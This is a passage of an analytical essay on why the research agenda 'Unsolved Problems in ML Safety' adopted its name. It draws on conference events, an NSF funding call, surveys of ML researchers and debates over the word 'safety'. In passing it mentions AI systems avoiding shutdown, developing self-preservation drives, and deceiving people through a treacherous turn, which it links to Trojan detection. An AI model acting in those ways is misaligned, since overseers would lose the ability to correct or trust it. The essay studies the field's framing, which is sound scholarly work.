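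It does support the content explanation, which predicts that members of the programme would use the name among themselves. The organizers could have called their students "AI Safety Scholars" when they advertised on these forums, and nobody there would have minded. Woodside's hope that the programme would give students a better credential than studying alone may complicate this, because people outside the community might also see the credential on a résumé. But he expected it to mean most to people who already knew the programme.

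### Prize money at NeurIPS

*NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* described the event as the first workshop at a leading ML conference, as far as its organizers knew, "to emphasize and explicitly discuss x-risks". *Live Panel Discussion with the Invited Speakers* (2022), on the NeurIPS website, lists the workshop as "Workshop on Machine Learning Safety". The call for papers invited work on the four areas from the 2021 agenda and described "ML Safety" as the umbrella term for them.

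The organizers offered $100,000 in prizes, half for the best papers and half for authors who adequately explained how their work related to existential risk from AI. The explanation had to engage with existing arguments for existential risk or with strategies for reducing it, which made it much the same exercise as the x-risk sheet.

The prize is the strongest evidence against the idea that the name was only a disguise, because the organizers offered people money to discuss existential risk, the subject a disguise would have hidden. They did so at an ML conference, where stigma should have been a serious concern. However, people rarely offer money for something that others will do anyway, so the organizers may have expected most ML researchers to leave existential risk out, either from fear of ridicule or because they had never thought about it. The offer also shows only what the organizers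 were willing to say, not how many researchers accepted the invitation.

The LessWrong announcement explained how academic workshops work and that most AI research appears at conferences. ML students already knew about conferences but might not know the arguments for existential risk, so the course had to explain them. "ML Safety" was bringing together two groups that each needed an introduction to the other, as one would expect of a boundary object, though Star's concept requires more than a shared name.

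The wording also varied by audience. The LessWrong announcement used the heading "X-Risk Analysis Prizes", while the fifth issue of the ML Safety Newsletter, which Hendrycks had designed for ML researchers, used "Awards for Best Papers and AI Risk Analyses". "AI risk" is milder, but anyone competing for an award would have had to learn what kind of risk the judges meant.

Other events around the same conference used both names. The *ML Safety Social NeurIPS 2022* was an informal meeting in the convention center for people working on "AI safety topics". *NeurIPS 2022*, a list of the conference's events, names the social's hosts as Orpheus Lummis and David Krueger, who had co-written the 2020 agenda on "human existential safety". Lummis also helped organize the *AI Safety Unconference NeurIPS 2022*, held in partnership with the Center for AI Safety, which suggested Bostrom's *Superintelligence*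 as background reading. So Lummis used "ML Safety" for an event on the conference programme and "AI Safety" for an independent one. This fits the idea that "ML" was the safer choice in official settings, but the unconference was first held in 2018 and may have just kept its name.

### Did the name get people in the door first?

Defenders of the stigma explanation can reply that the name only had to hide existential risk long enough to keep ML researchers from leaving before they had seen some interesting problems. The organizers could bring up extinction later. Woodside, Hendrycks and Zhang give this reply some support. They complained that most existing teaching materials assumed an unusual openness to existential risk, and they thought that efforts to bring in more ML researchers shouldn't assume it.

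The order of the course fits this reply, since eighteen lectures come before the section on existential risk. Woodside, Hendrycks and Zhang gave a more ordinary reason: courses on special topics usually end with the broader importance of their material. Both reasons may have played a part. A student who has already learned how Trojans work can also better judge whether Trojans resemble a treacherous turn.

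But if the first slide mentions existential risk, the name could have hidden the topic from students only until the first lecture. It may still have influenced who clicked on the link, just as a course called "Atmospheric Physics" might attract students who would not sign up for "The Climate Crisis". "Atmospheric Physics" would still be an accurate title if the course spent its last weeks on climate change. In the same way, "ML Safety" could make the subject more inviting to ML researchers without misleading them about it.

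The reply is more plausible as an account of the order of events. In 2021 Hendrycks and his co-authors published an agenda that ML researchers could accept without discussing extinction, and in 2022 he asked the same researchers to discuss it. On this view, the first paper prepared an audience for the second. But nine months is a short time to build an audience, and Hendrycks had explained the existential motive publicly online within weeks of the first paper.

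A proper test of the reply requires knowing how many people joined because of the name and took up existential risk afterwards. The Scholars programme cannot provide that number, because most of its students came from effective altruism. Without it, the reply and the content explanation are hard to tell apart, since both broadly predict that from 2022 onwards the organizers would use "ML Safety" and talk openly about extinction.

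### A government programme about safe learning systems

In February 2023 NSF, which funds much of American university research, invited proposals for a programme on machine learning and safety. NSF planned to spend $20 million over two years (*Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, 2023), making about nine awards each year of up to $800,000 for smaller projects and $1.5 million for larger ones. Its partners were the foundation Good Ventures and the funder Open Philanthropy, which recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme and filed it under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence".

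NSF defined a learning-enabled system as one with ML components, and gave examples from healthcare, criminal justice and finance. It listed several "notions of safety," including robustness, reliability under uncertainty or human error, resilience to rare extreme events, and safe behavior in unfamiliar settings, but gave no single definition. Applicants had to define safety precisely for their system, state which assumptions about its surroundings they relied on, and provide rigorous evidence that the system met their definition. Most of this seems to fit Varshney's view of safety engineering.

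But some of the NSF call is closer to Hendrycks's programme. NSF refused to fund proposals that increased safety mainly as a by-product of better performance on standard tasks, which is nearly the test that Hendrycks and Mazeika had proposed the year before. Its examples of failure include "competently achieving unintended objectives", which recalls Christiano's early definition of AI control. The call opens by describing AI systems that "rapidly increase in size, acquire new capabilities, and are deployed in high-stakes settings", and the public description of the ML Safety course begins with almost the same words.

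The resemblance is too close to be a coincidence, but it does not show that Hendrycks or his colleagues helped write the call. Someone at NSF or Open Philanthropy could have borrowed the sentence. Both organizations knew of Hendrycks, since he and Mazeika acknowledge that he held fellowships from each. NSF also ruled out research on protecting ML systems from attackers, although the ML Safety course devoted a whole lecture to it.

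NSF's introduction and description of the programme do not mention existential risk. That October, NSF announced the first $10.9 million in awards, which went to 11 projects according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. NSF again described the aim as systems that are "both safe and resilient". Researchers could have won a grant for work such as making hospital software more reliable without learning that one of the funders was worried about advanced AI.

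Of the four cases, this one looks most like the 2021 paper, because the grants could serve a purpose that the call did not state. However, the call did not use the name "ML Safety", so the omission cannot have depended on the name. The purpose was also hardly secret, since NSF named its partners and Open Philanthropy published its reason for the grant. NSF may have left out existential risk to avoid controversy, or because a public agency with a broad mission did not need to adopt its partner's main concern.

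## Did talk of existential risk put ML researchers off? Surveys and reading tests

Hendrycks left existential risk implicit in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* to avoid alienating ML researchers, a judgment he based mainly on personal experience. In 2022, others interviewed ML researchers about AI risk, surveyed their opinions and had them rate texts on the subject, so we can check his judgment against some evidence.

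A text on AI risk could put readers off in at least three ways. They may find the claim that AI could cause human extinction far-fetched, they may not know the jargon, or they may distrust the subject because they associate it with web forums and effective altruism.

These deterrents call for different remedies. If the claim puts readers off, authors can leave it out, but a new name won't help a paper that still makes it. If jargon puts them off, plain English should be enough under any name. The best reason to change the name is association, because a reader who sees "AI safety" in a title may guess who the authors are before reading any argument.

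### Interviews with 97 researchers

In February and early March 2022, about five months after the paper came out, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers. Gates chose 92 of them from the 2021 submissions to NeurIPS and ICML and found the other five through recommendations. Gates emailed researchers without an introduction, paid those who took part, and talked to them on Zoom for 40 to 60 minutes about reasons to worry about long-term risks from AI. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022) describes this procedure and presents 11 of the conversations.

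Gates asked about the argument that highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this would be dangerous. Of the 95 people who answered, 55 called the argument valid at some point. Gates also asked whether such systems would have an incentive to avoid being shut off, and 55 of 91 people called that argument valid at some point. These counts are generous because they include anyone who agreed even once. Of the same 91 people, 51 called the shut-off argument invalid at some point, so at least 15 gave both answers.

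About three quarters of the researchers had heard of "AI safety", but only 41% had heard of "AI alignment". Thirty people who had never heard of AI alignment still accepted the argument for it, so they evidently did not need to know the term to follow the reasoning.

Opinions varied by specialty, although the groups were small. Of the 19 people in computer vision who answered, 57% never accepted the alignment argument. Among the 17 people working on near-term safety or related topics, only 18% rejected it. Researchers who already studied reliability were therefore a promising audience, which fits Hendrycks's plan to start from problems they recognized.

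Gates asked some of the researchers whether they would work on alignment. Of the 55 who answered, 13 were potentially interested, and nearly all of these wanted more information, a specific research question or some incentive. Those who declined mostly had other priorities or skills, and some wanted to see examples of the risks in current systems. A list of research problems like the one in "Unsolved Problems" would address several of these concerns.

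Accepting the alignment argument also made almost no difference to whether people wanted to work on alignment. Among the 50 who answered both questions, 68% of those who accepted the argument did not want to, compared with 69% of those who rejected it. These figures support Hendrycks's doubts about recruiting people with philosophical arguments.

However, Gates estimated that usually fewer than 5% of the conference authors replied to the invitation, and thought this low response rate favored friendly people who liked to talk about their work or wanted the money. Someone who found the subject ridiculous could have ignored the email. Gates also tended not to ask skeptics about working on alignment, to avoid frustrating them, which suggests that some were already losing patience.

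Still, the interviews did not put off the people who took part. When Gates contacted 86 participants again five or six months later, 82 replied. About half said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it had led them to do something new in their work. None of the 13 who had expressed interest in alignment research were among those 12.

### Which texts they liked

Later in 2022, Gates and Collin Burns tested how ML researchers reacted to introductory texts. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022) reports on about 28 researchers, selected at random from authors at the three main ML conferences of 2021. Each participant went through the same texts and talks in the same order, and rated each on a seven-point scale for how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was.

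Participants rated eight items:

- "More Is Different for AI", blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of "Unsolved Problems"
- "Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI", a talk by Gates about the interviews
- "Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns", by Sam Bowman, who works on language models
- "Frequent arguments about alignment", by John Schulman, another co-author of "Unsolved Problems"
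- "Of Myths and Moonshine", by Stuart Russell
- "Current work in AI Alignment", a talk by Paul Christiano
- "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning", by Ajeya Cotra
- "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI", a talk by Joseph Carlsmith

The list goes from what they preferred most to what they preferred least. The table gives each item's rank on each question, with a range where items were roughly tied.

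| Item | Place in reading order | Liking | Agreement | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gates | 6 | 2 | 2–5 | 2 |
| Bowman | 1 (with Russell) | 3–5 | 2–5 | 3 |
| Schulman | 7 | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 |
| Russell | 1 (with Bowman) | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 |
| Christiano | 5 | 6–7 | not ranked | 4–7 |
| Cotra | 4 | 6–7 | 6–7 | 4–7 |
| Carlsmith | 3 | 8 | 6–7 | 8 |

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" was not on the list. One reader wondered how the paper would have done in the LessWrong discussion of *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* Gates and Burns concluded that the field needed more collections of problems that ML researchers could start on immediately, presented for a mainstream ML audience. The 2021 paper fits that description, but that doesn't show how the participants would have rated it.

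The results partly support Hendrycks. Participants liked Carlsmith's talk least, and it was the only item with "existential risk" in its title. In written comments, they repeatedly objected to philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on existential risk or fear. They wanted empirical evidence and to hear from AI researchers. Steinhardt's posts, which they liked best, barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk, as one LessWrong reader pointed out.

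But Gates's talk came second overall, and the same reader noted that it deals with alignment and existential risk throughout. Its reporting of other ML researchers' views may have helped. Bowman's essay was also among the better-liked texts, despite having "AI Safety" in its title. So neither discussing extinction nor using the older name was enough to make these readers dislike a text.

The ranking near the top is uncertain. Steinhardt's posts scored 5.7 for liking and Gates's talk 5.4, each with a standard error of about 0.2. One reader calculated that a gap at least this large would appear about 29% of the time if the two were equally popular. Everyone also heard Carlsmith's argument before Gates's, and this fixed order may have influenced the ratings.

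Another difficulty is that participants knew who had written each text. One reader suspected that people call an argument insightful when it comes from someone they respect and "speculative" when it comes from a stranger. The reader proposed repeating the test with the names swapped. Gates agreed that status mattered but doubted there would be resources for such a test. Status can't explain the whole ranking, though. Gates, who was not an AI researcher, came second, while Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, came sixth.

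Gates and Burns measured whether people liked the texts, and readers can like a text because agreeing with it requires so little of them. One commenter said the participants seemed to like arguments for AGI safety that left out the concerns about AGI safety. People could likewise approve of an agenda that omits extinction without changing their minds about extinction, and their approval would have been enough for Hendrycks's purposes in 2021.

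### Views on catastrophe, and guesses about colleagues

A view can carry more stigma than actual disagreement with it would explain. If many researchers privately take AI catastrophe seriously but think their colleagues would laugh, they will keep quiet, and their silence will seem to confirm that nobody cares. A survey can detect this by asking researchers both what they think and what they guess other researchers think.

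Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) did this for natural-language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* They had this kind of problem in mind, and one of their examples is a young researcher who avoids an important topic because it seems unlikely to get past reviewers.

Michael and colleagues ran the survey in May and June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Anyone could respond, but they analyzed only the 327 respondents who had co-authored at least two papers in the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of all the people who met this standard. They recruited through a professional mailing list, a conference, personal emails and social media, and promised a $10 donation to charity for each response. Americans were heavily overrepresented, and 37% of respondents had found the survey through Twitter.

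Respondents agreed or disagreed with a series of statements. The percentages leave out people who did not take a side.

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Understanding AGI and its risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% |
| Recent work on large models is a significant step toward AGI | 57% |
| AI could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% |
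| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% |

For each statement, respondents also guessed what share of their colleagues would agree, choosing among five ranges such as 20–40%. Their guesses for the two statements about AGI were close to the real split, and Michael and colleagues conclude that AGI was controversial and that the community knew it. Respondents were far off on another statement, guessing that 47% of their colleagues thought larger versions of existing systems could solve practically any important problem in NLP, when only 17% did. Michael and colleagues mention no such gap when they discuss the catastrophe statement, which is weak evidence that there was no large one.

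On AGI, then, there is no sign of a hidden majority that stayed silent because it misjudged its colleagues. But an author can judge opinion correctly and still have reason to be careful. Suppose that a paper goes to three reviewers, chosen at random from people with these views, and that a share $q$ of them rejects a claim in the paper. The chance that at least one of the three rejects it is

$$1-(1-q)^3$$

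For the claim about catastrophe, $q$ is 0.64 and the chance is about 95%. For the claim that AGI should be a priority, $q$ is 0.42 and the chance is about 80%. These are not the chances of a bad review, because a reviewer who rejects a claim in the introduction may still accept a good method. But they show why an author might leave out a claim the paper doesn't need, even when many people in the field believe it.

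Hendrycks could be right that most academics would not take up research on AGI alone, even though 58% of respondents wanted NLP researchers to give AGI priority. People can want a field to study something without wanting to do it themselves. Far fewer of Gates's interviewees were interested in doing the work than agreed with the arguments.

The 36% figure also doesn't measure belief in extinction by rogue AI. Bowman, one of the survey's co-authors, reported in *Survey of NLP Researchers* (2022) that respondents had understood the statement in very different ways. Some were thinking of a model that makes a mistake in unfamiliar conditions and sets off a weapons launch, which is the kind of robustness failure the 2021 paper describes. Others said that nuclear war was too extreme a comparison and that they would have agreed to something milder. "Plausible" is vague too, and one commenter noted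 that it could mean a 1% chance or merely that something isn't impossible.

Another result supports Hendrycks more. Among respondents, 23% expected that AI could transform society but did not think AGI should be a priority. Michael and colleagues suggest that people could discuss the large-scale effects of AI without debating AGI. Dropping the term "AGI" would have removed an obstacle for such readers.

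### Unfamiliar terms and familiar ideas

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) looked more closely at vocabulary. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written NeurIPS papers, and received 111 responses. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of whom Field knew through a fellowship in Cambridge.

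Field reports that 78% of respondents (77% in the main text) agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". Even if all the safety researchers in the survey agreed, about three quarters of the other respondents must have agreed as well. But 43% of all respondents thought that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, so at least a fifth must have held both opinions.

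The abstract also claims that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. This misstates the result. In the detailed figures, 21% knew the concept well or fairly well, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and the rest knew a little about it.

Most respondents were therefore unfamiliar with the term, yet 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. Field's survey and Gates's interviews suggest that a fair number of researchers will accept an idea from the alignment literature if someone explains it in ordinary words. "Unsolved Problems" took a similar approach, mentioning self-preservation without the usual term.

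Unfamiliar terms are also common within ML. In Field's sample, 43% had never heard of empirical risk minimization or knew it only by name, though it is the usual training method, whose limits Varshney had described. A researcher's unfamiliarity with a term doesn't necessarily mean they dislike the people who use it.

Field thinks that unfamiliarity may explain some of the skepticism about AI safety. Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to say that people overstate the risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in that opinion. The direction of cause is unclear, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The safety researchers both knew the terms and worried, so they may have produced part of the correlation.

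In Field's survey, each respondent read one of four texts, assigned at random. Three were warnings: Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine" again, an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy about several dangerous technologies, and part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a dramatic account of the near future. The fourth was a *WIRED* article about preventing the misuse of AI, which did not mention AGI or existential risk. If mentioning extinction put researchers off, the *WIRED* article should have had a clear advantage. Field found no statistically significant differences, though respondents rated Russell's text the most convincing.

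This is the most direct test of the claim, but it was small. Only 87 people continued to the last part of the survey, or about 22 per text. Because their answers varied so much, groups of that size could reliably detect only differences of about one point or more on the five-point scale, and a smaller effect could easily go unnoticed. The texts also differed in author, style and topic. Field's respondents answered after ChatGPT had changed how researchers saw AI, so their reactions may be weak evidence of how readers reacted in 2021.

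### What about effective altruism and the forums?

The claim that AI could cause human extinction clearly put some readers off. Participants in the reading test said so, and nearly two thirds of the NLP respondents who took a side rejected even a broader claim about catastrophe. Jargon seems to have been a smaller obstacle, since many people accepted the ideas without knowing the terms. There is least evidence on whether association put researchers off, which is the question that matters most for the choice of name.

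Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* is an example of the press associating talk of extinction with effective altruism. It criticizes how AI Impacts, an organization that polls AI researchers, framed a survey question in which half the respondents gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. It also describes effective altruism's growing focus on AI and reports the complaint that this distracts from present harms such as discrimination. An ML researcher who read the article could well make the same association, but the article doesn't show how many did, or whether it affected how they judged papers.

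Participants in the reading test said they wanted to hear from AI researchers. This might reflect distrust of outsiders or, equally, a reasonable preference for authors who know how the systems work. Gates and Burns could not tell which, because the texts differed in content, style and author all at once.

### An experiment on the name

None of these studies changed only the name of the field. An experiment could do this with four versions of a single abstract, for example about anomaly detection. Three would call the work "ML safety", "AI safety" and "AI alignment" respectively, and the fourth would give it no label. Experienced conference reviewers would each score one randomly assigned version on the usual form, without seeing the authors' names.

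The same experiment could separate the deterrents. Some versions would include a sentence about extinction, some would use alignment jargon in place of a plain description, and some would mention that the work first appeared on the Alignment Forum. Comparing only "ML safety" and "AI safety", a researcher could then estimate

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 N + \beta_2 E + \beta_3 J + \beta_4 F + \beta_5 NE + \text{error}$$

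where $N$ is 1 for "ML safety" and 0 for "AI safety", and $E$, $J$ and $F$ are 1 when the abstract includes the extinction sentence, the jargon or the forum. If reviewers object only to the claim, $\beta_2$ should be negative and $\beta_1$ close to zero. If they dislike what they associate with "AI safety", $\beta_1$ should be positive even when the abstract never mentions extinction. A positive $\beta_5$ would mean that the newer name makes the claim easier to accept.

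The sample would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $\delta$ points between two groups, each group needs about $16\sigma^2/\delta^2$ people, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores. If $\sigma$ is 1.5 points and the name changes scores by 0.3 points, each group needs about 400 people. At Field's response rate of 10%, the experimenter would have to invite about 8,000 reviewers, and estimating $\beta_5$ would require inviting even more.

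Reviewers should also choose which papers to read from a list of titles, because someone who dislikes a name may never read the abstract. The experiment would still measure what the names mean to reviewers now, and "AI safety" may have had a different reputation in 2021.

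## How people outside the programme read the name

Nobody has run an experiment on how outsiders read the name "ML Safety", so the best evidence is what they wrote, and very few of them wrote about the name. Most discussed "AI safety" in general, or the programme's problems and methods. Their reactions are still useful. A name chosen to suit ML researchers might have put off alignment researchers, who already worked on many of the same problems, and safety engineers, who already knew the phrase, might have expected something else.

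### Rohin Shah's response

In the October 2021 issue of the *Alignment Newsletter*, Rohin Shah let Hendrycks write the opinion on *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* and did not add his own, but he did comment on the new ML Safety Newsletter. He was "very excited" to see it because it covered papers that he considered relevant to safety but had no time to read. He didn't work in those areas and often found such papers hard to summarize or put in context. He thought Hendrycks, who had written many of them, would do it better. Shah told his readers to subscribe, since he did not plan to link to every issue.

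Shah quoted Hendrycks's statement that the newsletter should be "palatable" to ML researchers, and did not object to it or comment on the name. He saw a useful division of labor between people with different expertise, and he did not suggest that Hendrycks's motives or loyalties differed from his own. This is one friendly opinion from an editor who had just given Hendrycks several pages, but many alignment researchers read Shah.

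Other researchers commented on the paper before it came out. Hendrycks recalled that people he called "in-the-know" often gave him opposite advice. Some thought certain problems in the alignment section were unimportant, while others thought the same problems were the most critical. He and his co-authors tried to include most of the suggested directions, so their list was unlikely to exclude any one school of alignment research.

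### The objection to the forum posts

Hendrycks and Woodside met more resistance in 2022 with "Pragmatic AI Safety", their series for alignment researchers and effective altruists. One reader found it ironic that the longest post in a series with that title was about how ML researchers had made their systems more capable. The reader feared that the approach would reduce AI safety to finding good metrics for safe behavior. Worse, it seemed to give ML researchers the impression that they could make significant progress on safety "without really changing what they're doing".

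Woodside replied that the post was about how ML researchers find things out, and that the series dealt with safety techniques elsewhere. He argued that deep learning systems had become more capable largely through repeated experiment, with little help from mathematical theory, and he expected much the same for safety. He granted that a usable theory would give firmer guarantees. He therefore thought that anyone convinced that repeated experiment could never make AI safe should work on theory despite its poor record, but he was not convinced of this himself.

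The reader answered that theory had guided ML for decades before automated learning overtook it, and that this happened because learning produced more capable systems, not safer ones. Researchers had also used theory to predict some failures, including attacks on image classifiers, before anyone saw them in real systems. Since many people already worked by experiment, the reader thought it would help more to bring some of their experience to theoretical work.

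Woodside's argument from past success has a weakness. Researchers can raise a score by keeping whatever works without knowing why, but they can't learn to prevent an unrecoverable disaster by having one first. He could reply that they can learn from smaller failures of the same kind, which was the hope behind Amodei et al.'s "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". That reply depends on whether small failures resemble the large one, which is much of what the two of them disagreed about.

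The exchange is about the restriction to ML in the name "ML Safety", although the series had "AI Safety" in its title. Woodside later described the subject of the ML Safety course as "empirical ML-based AI safety", and this reader objected to limiting safety work in that way. The reader complained that the programme deferred too much to the habits of ML researchers, but did not accuse it of hiding its concern about extinction.

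### A safety engineer takes the course

*Introduction to ML Safety* borrowed many of its ideas from safety engineering, so a working engineer's reaction is especially interesting. *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course* describes the reaction of an engineer who had dealt with safety in the oil and gas industry and had never worked in ML. He had thought AI safety was mainly about AI that suddenly improves itself and abstract concepts such as agency. He was pleasantly surprised by the course's systematic framework and its accident models, which were familiar from industry.

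His experience also made him a demanding student. The course calculates risk by multiplying hazard, exposure and vulnerability. He preferred a formula that separates cause from effect:

$$\text{Risk} = \text{probability of occurrence} \times \text{severity of consequences}$$

Prevention then lowers the probability, and recovery measures lower the severity. He also questioned the claim that monitoring reduces exposure. For an engineer, exposure means being in contact with a hazard, but monitoring "exposes" a hazard only in the sense of revealing it. Woodside, who commented on a draft, fairly answered a related point by saying that if a detector recognizes a situation as dangerous for an AI system, its operators can stop using the system there, which does reduce exposure.

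The bow-tie model is a diagram with an accident in the middle, preventive barriers on the left and recovery measures on the right. The engineer pointed out that if the accident is an existential catastrophe, there is nothing useful to draw on the right. He also noticed that the course taught a more advanced accident model, which allows for causes that interact in complicated ways, but did not seem to use it again. He thought this might be because ML had not yet had a large accident to investigate.

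Several of his other doubts concerned whether particular topics belonged in the course at all.

| The engineer's doubt | Woodside's answer |
|---|---|
| The course buys time but does not tackle the "hard problem" | There are many hard problems, and people need to work on them step by step |
| Making an image classifier resist attacks may just make it a better classifier | Robust models tend to be less accurate |
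| It is unclear what planted Trojans have to do with an AI that deceives people | A Trojan triggers one behavior in one situation, perhaps like a treacherous turn, so learning to detect Trojans may help |
| A detector for proxy gaming only measures how well the programmer specified the goal | It could warn that a cheap measure had diverged from a better one that is costly to use, such as asking many people |
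| Systemic safety is not a barrier against accidents | Some of it is, such as preventing attackers from stealing a model |

The engineer's most basic doubt was whether the techniques would scale. Many of the examples involved image classifiers, and he was not convinced that a technique such as training on rotated pictures would help align a future AGI. Woodside agreed, but thought such techniques could show what kinds of things general robustness would require. This modest claim justifies studying image classifiers as practice for harder cases, but leaves open how much of the practice will carry over.

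The lecture on cyberdefense led the engineer to ask whether "ML safety" meant protecting humanity from ML systems that might develop into misaligned AGI, or protecting ML systems from people who might hijack them. He had understood AI safety to be mostly about protecting humanity. Woodside answered that a model stolen from a responsible developer and used irresponsibly could contribute to an existential catastrophe. His answer connects the two aims, but a student has to know the connection already to see why one name covers both.

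A reader of the review then suggested why the course didn't explain such connections more fully. The reader wrote that the course had two audiences, people already worried about existential risk and people interested only in the technical content. If the course emphasized extinction too much, the technical audience might think they had to accept the arguments before they could work on the problems, which might "turn them off". They might also recommend the course to fewer people, so fewer would encounter the material on existential risk. The reader supposed that the organizers had deliberately put the detailed links to existential risk in a separate forum post.

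This comes close to the stigma explanation, but the reader was discussing the course's contents, not its name. The engineer was unpersuaded. He thought it might be better to remove the chapter on existential risk, which Woodside had told him was unfinished, if it mostly quoted famous people and did not engage with the arguments. His main request was for a clearer explanation of how present-day ML could lead to an existential catastrophe, so for him the course had too little about extinction.

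### Disputes over the word "safety"

Alignment researchers argued much more about "safety" than about whether to put "ML" or "AI" in front of it. In *Branding*, the AGI safety researcher Steven Byrnes prefers "AGI safety" to "AI alignment". He writes that engineers, politicians and military leaders understand and value safety, while people new to the term "alignment" don't know what it means. "Safety" also covers work that is not exactly alignment, such as confining an AI, limiting it to particular tasks or forecasting its development. Both arguments apply equally well to "ML Safety", but Byrnes wanted to keep "AGI", a term Hendrycks and his co-authors had avoided.

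Others thought the breadth of "safety" was a drawback. The LessWrong question *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* said that "AI safety" had come to mean ethical and security concerns, and that existential risk needed a separate term. But the poster had seen only people from the rationality community, the circle around LessWrong, call "alignment" the preferred term, and asked whether any other professional or academic group agreed.

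One researcher on the Alignment Forum proposed "AI existential safety" instead, because "alignment" had come to mean both a technical problem and the whole effort to prevent extinction. Solving the technical problem would not guarantee survival. A small improvement in alignment might mainly increase demand for AI. Even perfectly aligned AI could be dangerous if it gave everyone enormous new abilities that people might use to destroy the world. Government policy or better methods of checking AI systems could reduce the risk without improving alignment.

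Hendrycks and his co-authors had used a similar argument to make alignment only one of four areas. They and this researcher both wanted a name for the larger subject, but only the researcher included "existential" in it. The academic history *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* also calls the field "AI Existential Safety" in its subtitle.

In the discussion that followed, one participant worried that people would shorten "AI existential safety" to "AI safety", which they often took to mean self-driving cars. Another thought the association with cars had done some good, because it made people think about extreme reliability. This participant doubted that any mainstream term could reliably mean catastrophe until the idea of catastrophic risk was itself mainstream. A third expected even "catastrophic risk" to lose its force as people applied it to accidents that killed dozens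 rather than millions.

An alignment researcher on the Effective Altruism Forum also found the word "safety" too narrow to describe the goal, because an AGI could be safe but useless. The researcher disliked the word's associations, such as with people who would refuse every risk however large the benefit. The researcher follows Yudkowsky in calling an AGI safe if deploying it carries no more than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people. This is very different from Varshney's definition of safety as reducing the risk and uncertainty of harm.

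Some definitions of "AGI safety" also exclude deliberate misuse. One participant in the Alignment Forum discussion compared the term to "nuclear weapons safety", which does not cover an authorized launch. On that definition, a murderer using an AGI to kill everyone would not be a failure of AGI safety if the AGI worked as intended. ML Safety, by contrast, includes detecting people who misuse a model. Because the new name kept the word "safety", people could still disagree about how much it covers.

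By 2026 the associations had changed again. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, written by a founding research director at the UK's AI Safety Institute, describes a researcher who claimed to "just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". It suggests that the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier. Yarin Gal, who held the same post at the institute, described his work as AI safety without adding the word "existential". The piece takes this as a sign that the effort to broaden "AI safety" and make it respectable had partly succeeded.

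The author mainly complains that the Trump administration and technology interests had linked "AI safety" with "wokeness" to dismiss worries about AI, and that some people had switched to "AI security" in response. This stigma differs from the one Hendrycks described in 2021, and leaving out existential risk would not have protected anyone from it. The author discusses at least half a dozen names for the field and its neighbors but never mentions "ML Safety", so for this veteran, at least, it had not become a rival to the older names.

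### What scholars mean by "AI safety"

In their 2024 ethnography, Ahmed and colleagues treat AI safety as an epistemic community, a network of people who share concerns and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. *What Is AI Safety?* quotes them as writing that its members are generally interested in preventing "catastrophic long-term events" that the deployment of machine learning systems might cause. Their account fits the ML Safety programme well. Hendrycks and his co-authors emphasized long-term risks from ML, and the programme's organizers recruited on the community's forums and offered prizes, two of the practices Ahmed and colleagues studied.

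Hendrycks wanted to change some habits of the community that Ahmed and colleagues describe, such as its reliance on trust and reputation. Their ethnography may reveal little about the people he hoped to recruit. A student who improves anomaly detectors and never visits LessWrong could be doing ML Safety research without belonging to that community.

Academics had noticed the community's closeness too. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, recalls that until recently most academics dismissed alignment and research on existential risk as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models work, compares their wariness to how people feel about someone trying to "recruit you to their religion". Her comparison suggests distrust of the community's members as well as their claims, which would be a reason to choose a name not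 associated with them. But she and Krueger were speaking about the field in general, and neither said a different name would have helped.

Saphra also says that safety has become a "super, super hot topic" in universities. Transformer connects the topic's rise to growing acceptance that AI could transform society. The same article argues that AI safety researchers gave up the "inherited legitimacy of academia" when they built their own forums and training programmes. Hendrycks sought that legitimacy through conferences and peer review, so he had identified much the same problem.

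*What Is AI Safety?*, by the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, examines how people use the field's name. It distinguishes the *manifest* concept, the one people think they are applying when they use a word, from the *operative* concept, the one that determines how they apply it. For example, a cook may say that "vegetarian" means "without meat" and still use the label for soup made with chicken stock.

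Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many researchers would define AI safety as roughly any research that aims to reduce harm from AI. But they find that researchers often use two narrower concepts in practice. On the Catastrophic Conception, the field is mainly or only about catastrophes that future systems might cause. On the Engineering Conception, work belongs to the field to the extent that it applies the methods of safety engineering.

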